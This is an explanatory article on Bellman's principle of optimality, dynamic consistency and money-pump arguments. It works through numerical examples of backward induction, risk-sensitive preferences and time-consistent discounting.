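# Bellman's principle of optimality, dynamic consistency and sequential money pumps

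## What are the principle of optimality, dynamic consistency and a money pump?

The principle of optimality states that when a decision is made in stages, whatever remains of a best plan must itself be a best plan from the point the agent has reached. The American mathematician Richard Bellman formulated it in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. It became the basis of dynamic programming, a method that solves a long problem by starting from its last step. Economists and philosophers study a related property, dynamic consistency, which an agent has when it later still prefers the plan it chose earlier. An agent with inconsistent preferences may be exposed to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

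### A crate of apples

A small example illustrates most of the definitions. A grower has a crate of apples. She can sell it to the village shop today for 8, or pay 1 to store it until the regional auction. The apples are equally likely to come out of storage sound or bruised. If they are sound, she can sell them for 20 at the auction or still sell them to the village shop for 8. If they are bruised, she can sell them to a juice maker for 4 or throw them away.

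| State | Action | Reward | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | sell to the shop | 8 | end |
| Start | store | −1 | Sound or Bruised, each with probability ½ |
| Sound | go to the auction | 20 | end |
| Sound | sell to the shop | 8 | end |
| Bruised | sell for juice | 4 | end |
| Bruised | throw away | 0 | end |

A state is a situation in which the grower may have to choose, an action is something she can do there, and a reward is the number she receives for that action. A discount factor, usually written γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size. A policy, or plan, gives an action for every state she might reach. A value function gives the discounted total reward she can expect from each state onward.

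An agent with two possible actions in each of three states has eight policies, and could calculate the value of each and pick the highest. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), Bellman called this the classical approach and thought it hopeless for sizable problems because it requires too much information. At any point, the agent only needs to know what to do in its current state, not the whole sequence of future decisions.

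Backward induction finds that prescription by solving the last choices first. At Sound, 20 beats 8, so the value of Sound is 20. At Bruised, 4 beats 0, so its value is 4. Storing is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 4) = 9.8, which beats the 8 available today. The best policy is to store the apples, then take them to the auction if they are sound and sell them for juice if they are not. Finding it took three comparisons. A problem with twenty states and two actions in each has over a million policies, but backward induction needs only twenty comparisons to find the best one.

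### Bellman's principle and Bellman's equation

The principle of optimality justifies the shortcut. Bellman wrote that in an optimal policy, whatever the first state and first decisions were, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that those first decisions produced. In the orchard, suppose someone claimed that the best policy was to store the apples and then sell sound ones to the shop. That policy is worth 4.4 at Start. Switching to the auction at Sound raises the value there by 12, which adds 0.9 × ½ × 12 = 5.4 at Start and brings the total to 9.8, so the proposed policy was not the best. A later improvement always raises the value at Start, at least when the agent adds up rewards in this way.

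Bellman's wording is a little stronger than it may look, since it covers *whatever* initial decisions the agent took, including bad ones. If the shop offered 12 today, selling at once would be best, and a policy that sells at Start but throws away bruised apples would lose nothing, because the agent would never have bruised apples. Read literally, the principle still rules that policy out. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002) reprints a passage from Bellman's autobiography in which a RAND colleague, Oliver Gross, complains that the principle is not rigorous. Bellman replied, "Of course not. It's not even precise." He thought a good principle should guide the intuition.

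The equation that goes with the principle is precise. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state s is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\,\right]$$

where r is the reward for the action that π picks in s, s′ is the state that follows, and the expectation averages over chance. For the best policy the agent takes the maximum over actions:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^{*}(s')\,\right]$$

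Both are Bellman equations, but the fixed-policy equation gives the value of a particular policy, while the equation with the maximum gives the value of the best one. Storing and then using the shop is a poor policy, and 4.4 is its correct value, so 4.4 satisfies the fixed-policy equation. Only 9.8 satisfies the equation with the maximum.

The earliest equations in the 1954 paper are simpler than these, with no discounting and a return that depends only on the final state. When Bellman adds chance, he remarks that maximising the return no longer has a meaning in general, and that "we must agree" to measure a policy by some average instead. The swap argument above depends on this agreement, and it may fail for an agent who cares about something other than an average, such as how widely the outcomes spread.

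An agent rarely knows the true value function and has to work with value estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the grower estimates the values as 8 at Start, 14 at Sound and 4 at Bruised. The Bellman error at each state is the left side of the equation with the maximum minus the right side, using these estimates. At Sound it is 14 − 20 = −6, and at Bruised it is zero. At Start the right side is the larger of 8 (sell) and −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 14 + ½ × 4) = 7.1 (store), so the error is 8 − 8 = 0. Her estimates are still Bellman-inconsistent, because a single non-zero error is enough.

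The entry for Start is wrong by 1.8 although its Bellman error is zero. The error at Sound has carried back to Start, where the two sides are equal but too low. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) distinguish the Bellman error from the value error, which is the distance from the true value. They recall that, for a fixed policy, the Bellman error is zero at every state and action exactly when the value error is. This guarantee doesn't hold if only some states and actions are checked. In one of their examples, every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the data cover only the step from one state to the next. Estimates of 9 for the earlier state and 10 for the later one pass the test because 9 is 0.9 times 10. Estimates of 9,000 and 10,000 would also pass.

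### When the last chooser disagrees

So far, the grower has preferred the auction to the shop both at Start and after opening the storeroom and finding sound apples. Preferences that agree in this way are dynamically consistent. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, describes dynamic consistency as a match between an agent's preferences over contingent plans and its preferences once the contingency has occurred.

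Now suppose that only the last ranking changes. The auction begins at dawn and is a long drive away. At Start she took the drive into account and still valued the auction at 20. On the morning itself she would rather stay in bed and sell the apples to the shop for 8, although she has learned nothing new about prices or roads. The rest of the plan she thought best at Start is no longer what she prefers when she reaches it. Storing only made sense as the first step of a plan worth 9.8. The plan she actually carries out is worth 4.4 by the rewards she used at Start, which is less than the 8 she turned down.

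Economists often treat a dynamically inconsistent person as two people. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) does this in a two-period model. Agent 1 makes the first choice as part of a plan, and Agent 2 then makes the remaining choice according to her own preferences, so she may not follow the plan. In the paper's consumption example, Agent 1 decides how much to consume in the first period, and Agent 2 decides how much to consume in the two periods after it. Each agent applies an additional discount factor to everything after her own current period.

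*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) defines preferences as time-inconsistent if the best plans from two different dates prescribe different actions for the same later situation. This definition covers any cause of disagreement, including a dislike of variance. In a narrower sense, time inconsistency means a preference reversal caused by the passage of time alone. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the standard example of an agent who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Thirty days later, when the $100 is available immediately, the agent switches to preferring it.

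An agent can change her mind without being dynamically inconsistent. If the grower found her apples sound and then heard that the auction house had burned down, selling to the shop would not be inconsistent, because she had made no plan for that contingency. Hill argues more generally that the contingencies that matter are the ones the agent had in mind when planning, and that a theorist who draws a different decision tree can see inconsistency where there is none.

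Definitions also differ on whether the term applies to preferences or to conduct. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, call an agent dynamically consistent in a decision problem if at every choice point it carries out the plan it chose at the first. A grower who knows that she will not make the drive, and therefore sells at Start, passes that test because she keeps to her plan. She fails on Hill's definition, since her preferences at Sound still contradict her preferences at Start. Hill's definition is more revealing here, because an agent who foresees such a conflict can keep it from affecting whether she follows her plan, even though the conflict remains.

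### Paying for what was free

The classic money pump works even if the agent's preferences stay fixed. Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the argument in 1955, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells it with computers. Alex prefers type A to type B, type B to type C, and type C to type A, and would pay a dollar each time to swap a computer for one he or she prefers. Alex starts with a type C and $100. A trader offers a B for the C and a dollar, then an A for the B and a dollar, then a C for the A and a dollar. Alex accepts all three offers and has a type C again but only $97, and Alex's preferences do not prevent a fourth trade.

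The argument needs the fee because an agent with circular preferences who would never pay to act on them could keep trading forever and lose only time. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would still trade the other for a slightly worse version of the preferred thing, for instance one that comes with a little less money.

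Gustafsson's argument also requires that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free even though it *knew in advance* what decisions it would face. A trader who knows more than the customer can profit from sensible people, so a loss to such a trader shows little about the customer's preferences. The story of Alex doesn't meet this standard, because the offers arrive unannounced and Alex treats each one as if it were the last.

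Alex has suffered a sure loss, meaning an outcome that is worse in every possible case than one the agent could have had by refusing all trades. Alex has a type C computer and $97, but could have kept a type C computer and $100. A sure loss is different from bad luck, such as when the grower who plans to drive to the auction finds bruised apples. Her total is then −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, less than the 8 she refused, but it would have been 17 with sound apples, so the gamble was reasonable.

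For the grower who stays in bed, the figures are 6.2 with sound apples and 2.6 with bruised ones, both less than 8. If paying for storage counts as a trade, she makes a sure loss. At best, she has paid 1 to sell the same apples to the same shop at the same price, one step later. Nobody set out to exploit her, but a warehouse owner who knew her habits could profit from them.

### Two faults under one word

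The grower who stays in bed could naturally be called inconsistent, and so could Alex. In both cases the problem is in the agent's preferences. The grower ranks the same two options one way at Start and the opposite way at Sound. Alex's rankings never change, but they form a cycle.

The grower with the notebook is inconsistent in a different sense. On every date she wants the largest discounted total, and if she had sound apples she would drive to the auction. But she has written 14 where she should have written 20. Storage therefore looks to be worth 7.1, so she sells at Start for 8 and gives up 1.8 in expected value. Evans and colleagues make the same distinction in their model of human choice, which treats false beliefs and temporal inconsistency as separate departures from optimal behaviour and allows an agent to have either or both.

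A grower who foresees that she will stay in bed and a grower with the bad notebook both sell at Start for 8, so behaviour alone may not tell them apart. Evans and colleagues describe a similar problem in a simulated town, where a walker takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that she knows would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Their method infers which preferences and beliefs could have produced a walk, and it does not rule out either explanation.

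The two growers would respond differently to last year's auction results. The one with the notebook would correct the price from 14 to 20, find that storing is worth 9.8, and store her apples. The one who expects to stay in bed would change nothing, because she already had the right price.

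## Which preferences satisfy the principle of optimality?

An agent who, unlike the grower, does not simply average over chance outcomes may find that making a better choice later makes the whole plan worse.

Suppose an agent dislikes uncertainty and scores a plan by its mean payoff minus twice its variance. A fair coin is tossed. Tails pays 10, and heads lets the agent choose between 10 and 12. The plan "take 10" pays 10 for certain and scores 10. The plan "take 12" pays 10 or 12 with equal probability, so its mean is 11, its variance is 1 and its score is 11 − 2 × 1 = 9. Before the toss, the agent therefore plans to take 10. After heads, both options are certain, so they score 10 and 12, and the agent prefers 12. The rest of the original best plan is no longer optimal, which violates the principle of optimality.

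The variance of a plan is the average of the variances within its branches plus the variance between the branches' means. Taking 12 moves the mean of the heads branch away from that of the tails branch, which lowers the plan's score by 2 points before the toss. Once the coin has landed, only one branch is left and this penalty disappears. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* explains that mean-variance preferences are in general time-inconsistent because variance is not linear in the probabilities. A plain average is linear, so each branch contributes its own payoff times its probability, whatever the other branches contain, and a better choice after heads can only raise the average.

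### Pitis's representation theorem

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked which preferences lead to a Bellman equation if nobody assumes rewards or discounting at the outset. The agent has preferences over prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a plan to follow from there, and over lotteries whose prizes are prospects. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, restated the result for deterministic plans, so that all the chance comes from the environment. (The agent's own randomising gets separate treatment there, and leads to the "soft" Bellman equation.)

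Four of the axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory:

- Asymmetry: an agent that prefers p to q does not also prefer q to p.
- Negative transitivity: an agent that does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, does not prefer p to r. Together with asymmetry, this rules out Alex's circular ranking of computers.
- Independence: an agent that prefers p to q also prefers a mixture of p and r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions.
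- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse. No prospect is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it settles everything.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when outcomes can be assigned utilities so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

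The other axiom, dynamic consistency, applies to two plans that begin with the same action a and differ only afterwards. The agent must prefer the first plan at state s if and only if it prefers that plan's continuation after taking a but before seeing the next state.

From these axioms Pitis derives

$$V(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s', \Pi)\right]$$

where aΠ is the plan "take a, then follow Π", and γ(s,a) is positive. Neither R nor γ depends on the continuation Π.

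A numerical example shows why the relation must be a straight line. Suppose that after the agent takes a, continuing with plan A is worth 0, plan B 10 and plan C 4. The agent is then indifferent between C and a lottery that gives B with probability 0.4 and A with probability 0.6. By dynamic consistency, it must also have been indifferent between them at s. So if "a, then A" is worth 3 at s and "a, then B" is worth 11, "a, then C" must be worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 11 = 6.2. All three values lie on the line 3 + 0.8 × (value of continuing), and by the same reasoning, so does the value of every other continuation. Here R(s,a) is 3 and γ(s,a) is 0.8.

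Because γ is positive, a better continuation always makes the whole plan better. Under expected utility, improving the plan at one possible next state raises the expectation if that state has positive probability. The swap argument from the orchard therefore works for every agent that satisfies the axioms.

In the coin example, the mean-variance agent violates independence but is dynamically consistent in the sense just defined. After agreeing to the toss and before seeing the coin, it still ranks "take 10" first. It violates independence because it prefers a sure 12 to a sure 10, but when the coin mixes each of them with the same third payoff of 10, it prefers the mixture without the 12. Under Hill's definition of dynamic consistency, which concerns preferences after the contingency has occurred, the reversal would itself be a violation.

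The 2019 paper also assumes that preferences do not depend on the date or on past history, and that the agent is indifferent between plans that differ only in what they prescribe for situations that will never arise. Finally, it assumes that what happens in the distant future eventually stops mattering. Pitis calls this last condition horizon continuity and does not use it to derive the formula.

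The result is more general than the usual Bellman equation, because γ can vary with the state and the action. Pitis illustrates this with a walker on one of three parallel paths along a cliff, who can step down one level at a time but cannot climb up. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, and staying on the middle path forever has a utility of 0. From the middle path, stepping down at once to the pleasant low path has a utility of 80, and waiting one step first has a utility of 70. From the high path, going down as fast as possible has a utility of 70, and waiting one step first has a utility of 60.

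With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the reward for a step would have to be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 along the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 along the high path. Staying forever would then be worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high one, which reverses the walker's ranking. Every other fixed factor below 1 reverses it too. If the factor can differ between the paths, the rewards can match the walker's values. A step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, which gives 50 for staying forever and 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for waiting one step. A step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875.

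The factor can exceed 1 in some places. If the walker on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle path, trying to stay on the high path has a finite value of 182.5 even with a factor of 1.2, because the walker eventually trips.

For any fixed discount factor below 1, Pitis constructs a reward function that still preserves the optimal policy and its values. This function may rank inferior policies in the wrong order, though, which matters to an agent that never finds the optimal policy.

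### Monotonicity

Backward induction does not require expected utility. In the 1960s and 1970s, the operations researchers L. G. Mitten and Matthew Sobel developed forms of dynamic programming with weaker assumptions about how an agent ranks plans. Pitis based the dynamic consistency axiom partly on Sobel's work. The main requirement in this tradition is monotonicity. If one continuation is at least as good as another from every state that an action may lead to, then the action followed by the first continuation must be at least as good as the same action followed by the second.

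Monotonicity is enough for backward induction to find a best plan in a finite problem. If we replace any plan's last-stage choices with the best ones available there, monotonicity ensures that the plan gets no worse. Repeating this at each earlier stage produces the plan that backward induction finds, so that plan is at least as good as any other.

An agent that judges every plan by its worst possible payoff satisfies monotonicity, although it ignores probabilities. In the coin example, "take 10" and "take 12" both have a worst payoff of 10, so they tie as best plans before the toss. Backward induction picks "take 12", since the agent prefers 12 to 10 after heads. But "take 10" is equally good before the toss, so what remains of a best plan after the toss may not be best, and Bellman's principle fails as a claim about *every* best plan.

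*Risk averse stochastic programming* (2018) makes the same distinction. Its ordinary definition of dynamic consistency only requires that a weak preference at the later date also holds at the earlier date. This is not always enough to make every optimal policy time-consistent, so the paper adds a strict version. Expected utility also satisfies the strict version, because an improvement with positive probability always raises the average. The mean-variance agent violates even the weak version. Taking 12 is better after heads and makes no difference after tails, yet it lowers the score from 10 to 9.

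### Backward induction without subtree perfectness

All these agents can rank any two plans. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) drops that assumption. Its agent has a choice function, which selects the options in any set that the agent finds acceptable. If two options are selected, the agent may be unable to compare them rather than indifferent between them.

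A choice function is subtree perfect if the agent's acceptable plans for a whole decision tree, restricted to any later part that those plans can reach, are exactly its acceptable plans for that part considered alone. *Dynamic Programming and Subtree Perfectness for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Rewards* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) formulates the principle of optimality as only half of this condition, namely that every acceptable plan for the whole tree continues in an acceptable way. Subtree perfectness also requires the converse, that every acceptable continuation from a point the acceptable plans can reach belongs to an acceptable plan for the whole tree.

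Their counterexample uses an agent that rejects an option only when some other option is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. With some numbers filled in, the agent first chooses between taking gamble Z and moving on to a second choice between X and Y:

| Gamble | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 6 |
| Y | 9 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 7 |

At the second choice the agent can't rule out either X or Y, because each is better in one kind of weather. Using backward induction, the agent therefore compares both with Z at the first choice. Z is better than X in both kinds of weather, so X is ruled out, leaving Y and Z. Comparing all three gambles at once gives the same answer, so backward induction works here.

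Subtree perfectness still fails. The agent may pass up Z because it intends to take Y. When it reaches the second choice, X is acceptable again if the agent considers only the remaining options. If it then picks X, it will get 4 or 6 when it could have had 5 or 7.

Huntley and Troffaes also break the principle of optimality down into two simpler conditions. An option that is acceptable in a set must remain acceptable in any subset that contains it. And if an option is acceptable when the agent adds the same gamble to every option, it must be acceptable without the addition. For backward induction to reproduce the full set of acceptable plans, removing unacceptable options must also not change which of the others are acceptable, because backward induction discards options as it goes.

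The condition about adding a gamble is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose the chance of a wet summer is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent, and a farmer ranks options by their lowest possible expected value. The farmer can have 4 for certain or a crop that pays 10 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one. The crop's expected value may be as low as 2, so the farmer takes the 4. If the farmer has already planted another crop that pays nothing in a wet summer and 10 in a dry one, adding the wet-weather crop guarantees 10 in total, while adding the certain 4 gives an expected total that may be as low as 6. The best plan for the whole season therefore includes the wet-weather crop, but the farmer would turn it down when considering the second decision alone.

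Theorists call this rule Γ-maximin. Huntley and Troffaes compare it with three other rules for agents who have a range of plausible probabilities instead of one:

| Rule | Can it rank any two options? | Does backward induction work? | Is it subtree perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility: accept options that are best under at least one plausible probability | no | yes | no |
| Maximality: accept options that no single rival beats under every plausible probability | no | yes | no |
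| Γ-maximin: pick the option with the highest worst-case expected value | yes | no | no |
| Interval dominance: reject an option if its highest expected value is below another's lowest | no | no | no |

Subtree perfectness requires a complete ranking of the options, a form of independence, and a technical condition about gambles that pay the same in every case still possible. E-admissibility and maximality fail because they do not rank the options completely. Γ-maximin ranks them completely but fails the independence requirement. Huntley and Troffaes suggest that people rarely distinguish the principle of optimality from subtree perfectness because most decision theory assumes a complete ranking, under which the two almost coincide.

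### Foolish actions with probability zero

Even an agent that maximises expected value can have an optimal policy that includes a foolish action. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample in which the policy prescribes such an action at the second stage, in a state that the agent reaches with probability zero.

For example, a spinner's pointer can stop at any position on a dial, after which the agent may take 10 or nothing. One policy takes nothing if the pointer stops exactly at north and takes the 10 otherwise. Stopping exactly at north is possible but has probability zero, so the policy has an expected value of 10, and no other policy does better. Its remainder at north is not optimal, because the agent could take the 10 there. Unlike the grower who sells at Start and so never has bruised apples, the agent has not ruled out north by its own choices.

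One way to make the principle hold is to weaken the definition of an optimal policy, but *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* recommends working with the optimality equations instead. The Bellman equation with the maximum holds at every state, including north, where it gives a value of 10.

Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, prove a limited form of the principle for standard discounted problems. If a policy is optimal from today's state, it is also optimal, with probability one, at the states it leads to. Call the gap between the best possible value at a state and the value of the agent's policy there the shortfall at that state. Today's shortfall is at least as large as the discounted expected shortfall any number of steps later. If the policy is optimal from today's state, today's shortfall is zero, so the expected later shortfall is zero too. Since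 a shortfall is never negative, the later shortfall must be zero with probability one.

Under some policies, the agent has a positive probability of eventually reaching any part of the state space from any state. Stachurski and colleagues show that if such a policy is optimal from one state, it is optimal from every state, provided this mixing is strong enough in a precise technical sense. Weaker mixing suffices if the policy is also continuous. This result is useful in practice because many learning algorithms maximise value only from a chosen starting point. The orchard does not mix in this way because the grower never returns to Start.

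### Enlarging the state

Some failures occur only because the state leaves out something the agent cares about. The farmer who turned down the wet-weather crop would take it if the state at the second decision included the crop already in the ground.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, give the example of an agent that should collect a certain number of apples, say three. Whether it should pick another one depends on how many it already has, so no rule based only on its location can be optimal. Their remedy is to add a running total, called the stock, to the state. If the stock starts at −3 and each apple adds 1, the agent should pick apples until the stock reaches zero. The same agent collects two apples if its stock starts at −2. When there is discounting, the stock after a reward r is

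$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}$$

The division keeps past rewards on the same scale as the rewards still to come.

With the stock in the state, the agent can optimise many features of the total return besides its mean. Ávila Pires and colleagues identify two conditions for this that are necessary and sufficient when the problem has a finite number of steps. First, if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, choosing the starting point at random must not reverse the ranking. Second, multiplying all returns by the discount factor must not reverse a ranking. Together, these conditions are equivalent to monotonicity. In a finite problem without discounting, the expected utility of the total return satisfies them for any utility function. Marthe and colleagues had earlier found that, without the stock, dynamic programming could handle only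 linear and exponential utilities.

For problems without a final step, the two conditions are no longer sufficient. The proofs also assume that a small change in the return distribution changes the score by at most a proportionate amount. Whether this assumption is necessary is an open question.

The mean-variance score fails the condition about random starting points, as the coin showed. Recording past rewards doesn't help directly, because the agent has received nothing when the coin lands. But the variance is the smallest value that the mean squared distance from a fixed number b can take, so the score can be written as

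$$\mathbb{E}[X] - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) = \max_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[X - 2(X-b)^2\right]$$

For any fixed b, the right side is an ordinary expected utility, so backward induction works. In the coin example, the best combination is b = 10 with the plan "take 10". If the agent keeps that target as part of its state, then after heads it takes 10 as planned, because taking 10 is worth 10 and taking 12 is worth only 12 − 2 × 4 = 4.

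Bäuerle and Ott used a similar method in 2011 for conditional value-at-risk, which is the average payoff over the worst given fraction of outcomes. This measure also produces reversals. Suppose an agent cares about the average of the worst half, and a fair coin is tossed. Heads pays 20, and tails offers a choice between 4 for certain and a 50-50 gamble between 0 and 10. Before the toss, the worst half is everything that can happen after tails, so planning to gamble scores 5 and planning to take the sure payoff scores 4. If the agent applies the same rule again after tails, the gamble scores only 0, because its worst half is now the 0 payoff, and the agent takes the 4.

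Moghimi and Ku (2025) argue in *Beyond CVaR* that learning methods that apply one fixed risk measure at every step have this kind of inconsistency. Their algorithm instead optimises the risk of the whole return, measured by a weighted average of conditional values-at-risk for different fractions. It adds the discounted rewards so far and the current discount to the state. They also calculate how the agent's attitude to risk must change along the way for the original policy to remain optimal. In the gamble example, the fraction would rise from one half to one after tails, so the agent would compare plain averages, 5 against 4, and gamble as planned.

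In these cases the theorist decides what to add to the state. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the addition from the agent's preferences. For instance, how much someone enjoys a level of consumption may depend on what they are used to. In the worst case, the state must contain the entire past. Haskell's method treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same physical situation, the agent is indifferent between them under every shared continuation plan, and they remain equivalent after every shared next step. No smaller memory can support the same kind of recursive evaluation. Under some conditions on the available choices, the optimal values satisfy a Bellman equation on the reduced state, and the resulting policy is as good as any that uses the full history.

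Haskell assumes dynamic consistency as an axiom about preferences over full histories. Enlarging the state can reveal that preferences are consistent when a poorer description hid this, but it can't make conflicting preferences consistent. If the mean-variance agent still computes its original score after heads, it will prefer 12 even if it remembers the toss perfectly.

### Keeping a plan without consistent preferences

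The agent that carries the target b = 10 keeps to its plan, and an observer would see no inconsistency. But its original score now favours 12, so something has to hold it to the old target. Huntley and Troffaes point out that an agent who fixes a whole plan in advance may have only its own resolve to hold it to that plan. They suggest that planning this way may suit only cases where the agent can't change its mind, for example because it has told others in advance what to do.

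Investment theory has the same problem. An investor can work out the best mean-variance policy at the start and commit to it, but *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) notes that the investor may later reconsider the policy for the remaining time. The new policy will generally be different, because the later objective does not match the original one.

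Preferences can also adapt over time to remain consistent. *Who Are I* (2021) describes agents of this kind, which the economist Mark Machina proposed in 1989, and reports that some mean-variance models become consistent if the trade-off between mean and variance changes in the right way. Changing the trade-off wouldn't be enough in the coin example, because neither option has any variance after heads and any positive weight on the mean still favours 12.

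*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) adopts a definition of consistency that considers only the policies the agent has left itself. If an investor may only buy and hold, the purchase is automatically time-consistent because no deviation is possible. The paper acknowledges that this definition does not ensure that today's decisions will make the investor happy later.

An agent may also keep its plan only because the payoffs happen to allow it. Suppose the coin agent subtracts half the variance instead of twice the variance. The plan "take 12" then scores 11 − ½ × 1 = 10.5, which beats 10, and after heads the agent still wants 12. If the larger prize is 15, however, the plan to take it has a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 6.25, so it scores 9.375. The agent therefore plans to take 10, but after heads it wants 15. However small the weight on variance, a large enough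 prize produces the same reversal, and someone could offer to sell the agent a commitment to take 10 before the toss.

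## Why do plans change, and what do naive and sophisticated choosers do?

The coin agent changed its mind after a toss had ruled out one branch, but a plan can also change just because time has passed. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period, who picks the best plan today and is free to reconsider it later. Strotz concluded that the consumer will generally not stick to the plan, even if everything the consumer expected about future wants and means comes true.

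The consumer gives each future date a weight that depends on how far away it is. The best plan spreads the goods so that a little more consumption would bring the same weighted benefit at every date. A year later, every remaining date is a year closer. Unless all the weights have changed in the same proportion, the weighted benefits are no longer equal under the old plan, and the consumer prefers a different one.

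Plans can change because the weights depend on how far away an event is. Strotz might look forward to champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason is as strong in June as in September. But if he discounts the champagne because September is far off, its weight will probably rise as the day approaches.

Strotz described three kinds of people who face this problem. Some never notice it, and keep making plans and dropping them. He called them spendthrifts, and later writers call them naive. Others precommit, by removing their later options or arranging a penalty for abandoning the plan. Strotz chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. A third group can't bind themselves but know that they would abandon their original plan, so they look for the best plan among those they "will actually follow". Strotz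 called this consistent planning, and it is what a sophisticated chooser does. The economist Robert Pollak developed the contrast between naive and sophisticated choosers in his 1968 paper *Consistent Planning*.

Strotz thought precommitment would be more common if people were more certain about their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are uncertain, they will also pay to keep their options open.

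### Which discounting keeps a plan in place?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which weights avoid the problem. At date k, their agent gives a reward at date t the weight $d^k_t$, and it wants the largest weighted sum of expected rewards. The list of weights used at date k is that date's discount vector. The discounting is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the agent's best plan stays the same whichever date's weights it uses. This is true exactly when, for each date k, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

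$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

In words, each later discount vector must be a rescaling of what remains of the first.

Half of the proof is immediate. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every plan's value by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

For the other half, suppose that a later vector is not a rescaling of the first. Then the relative weight of some two dates has changed. Suppose the agent chooses between one reward at the earlier date and another at the later one, with nothing else at stake. If the ratio of the rewards falls between the old and new exchange rates, then at date 1 the agent will prefer one reward, and at date k the other.

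For example, suppose an agent gives full weight to the present and half weight to every later date. At date 1 it weights dates 2 and 3 equally, but at date 2 it gives date 2 twice the weight of date 3. It can have either 10 at date 2 or 15 at date 3. At date 1 these are worth 5 and 7.5, so it plans to wait. At date 2 they are worth 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10.

Now suppose that the weights depend only on delay, as Strotz assumed. Let D(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away, with D(0) = 1. A reward at date t has weight D(t − 1) at date 1 and D(t − 2) at date 2. The theorem requires D(t − 2) = α D(t − 1) for every t from 2 onward, with the same α throughout. Each further step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by 1/α. If we write γ for 1/α, then D(1) = γ, D(2) = γ², and in general

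$$D(n) = \gamma^n.$$

This is geometric discounting, which the Bellman equation uses. Strotz had reached the same conclusion for continuous time and called it the harmony case.

If the weights can also depend on the calendar date, many other patterns are consistent, because an agent can adopt any weights at date 1 as long as it keeps them. For instance, an agent that values every reward before the year 2050 equally and ignores everything afterwards will never revise its plan. An agent that always values the next ten years equally and ignores everything afterwards may revise its plan, because its cut-off moves as time passes.

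### Consistency, stationarity and time invariance

Economists have often taken Strotz's result to mean that only geometric discounting is rational. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, argues that this view runs together three properties that Halevy separated in 2015. Suppose an agent chooses between a smaller reward and a larger one that comes later. Each property requires the choice to stay the same when something moves to a later date:

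| Property | What moves later |
|---|---|
| Time consistency | only the date of the decision |
| Stationarity | both rewards, by the same amount |
| Time invariance | the decision and both rewards, by the same amount |

Halevy proved that preferences with any two of three properties (stationarity, time invariance and time consistency) also have the third. Preferences can have just one of them, though. In an example from Drouhin, the agent at date t gives a reward at date s the weight t/s. These preferences are time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant.

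At date 1, this agent prefers 10 now to 15 at date 2, because 15 × ½ is only 7.5. If both rewards come ten steps later, it prefers the 15, because 15/12 = 1.25 is more than 10/11 ≈ 0.91. This violates stationarity. When date 11 arrives, the agent still prefers to wait for the 15, because 15 × 11/12 = 13.75 is more than 10, so it keeps to its plan. It violates time invariance, because it takes an immediate 10 at date 1 but refuses one at date 11.

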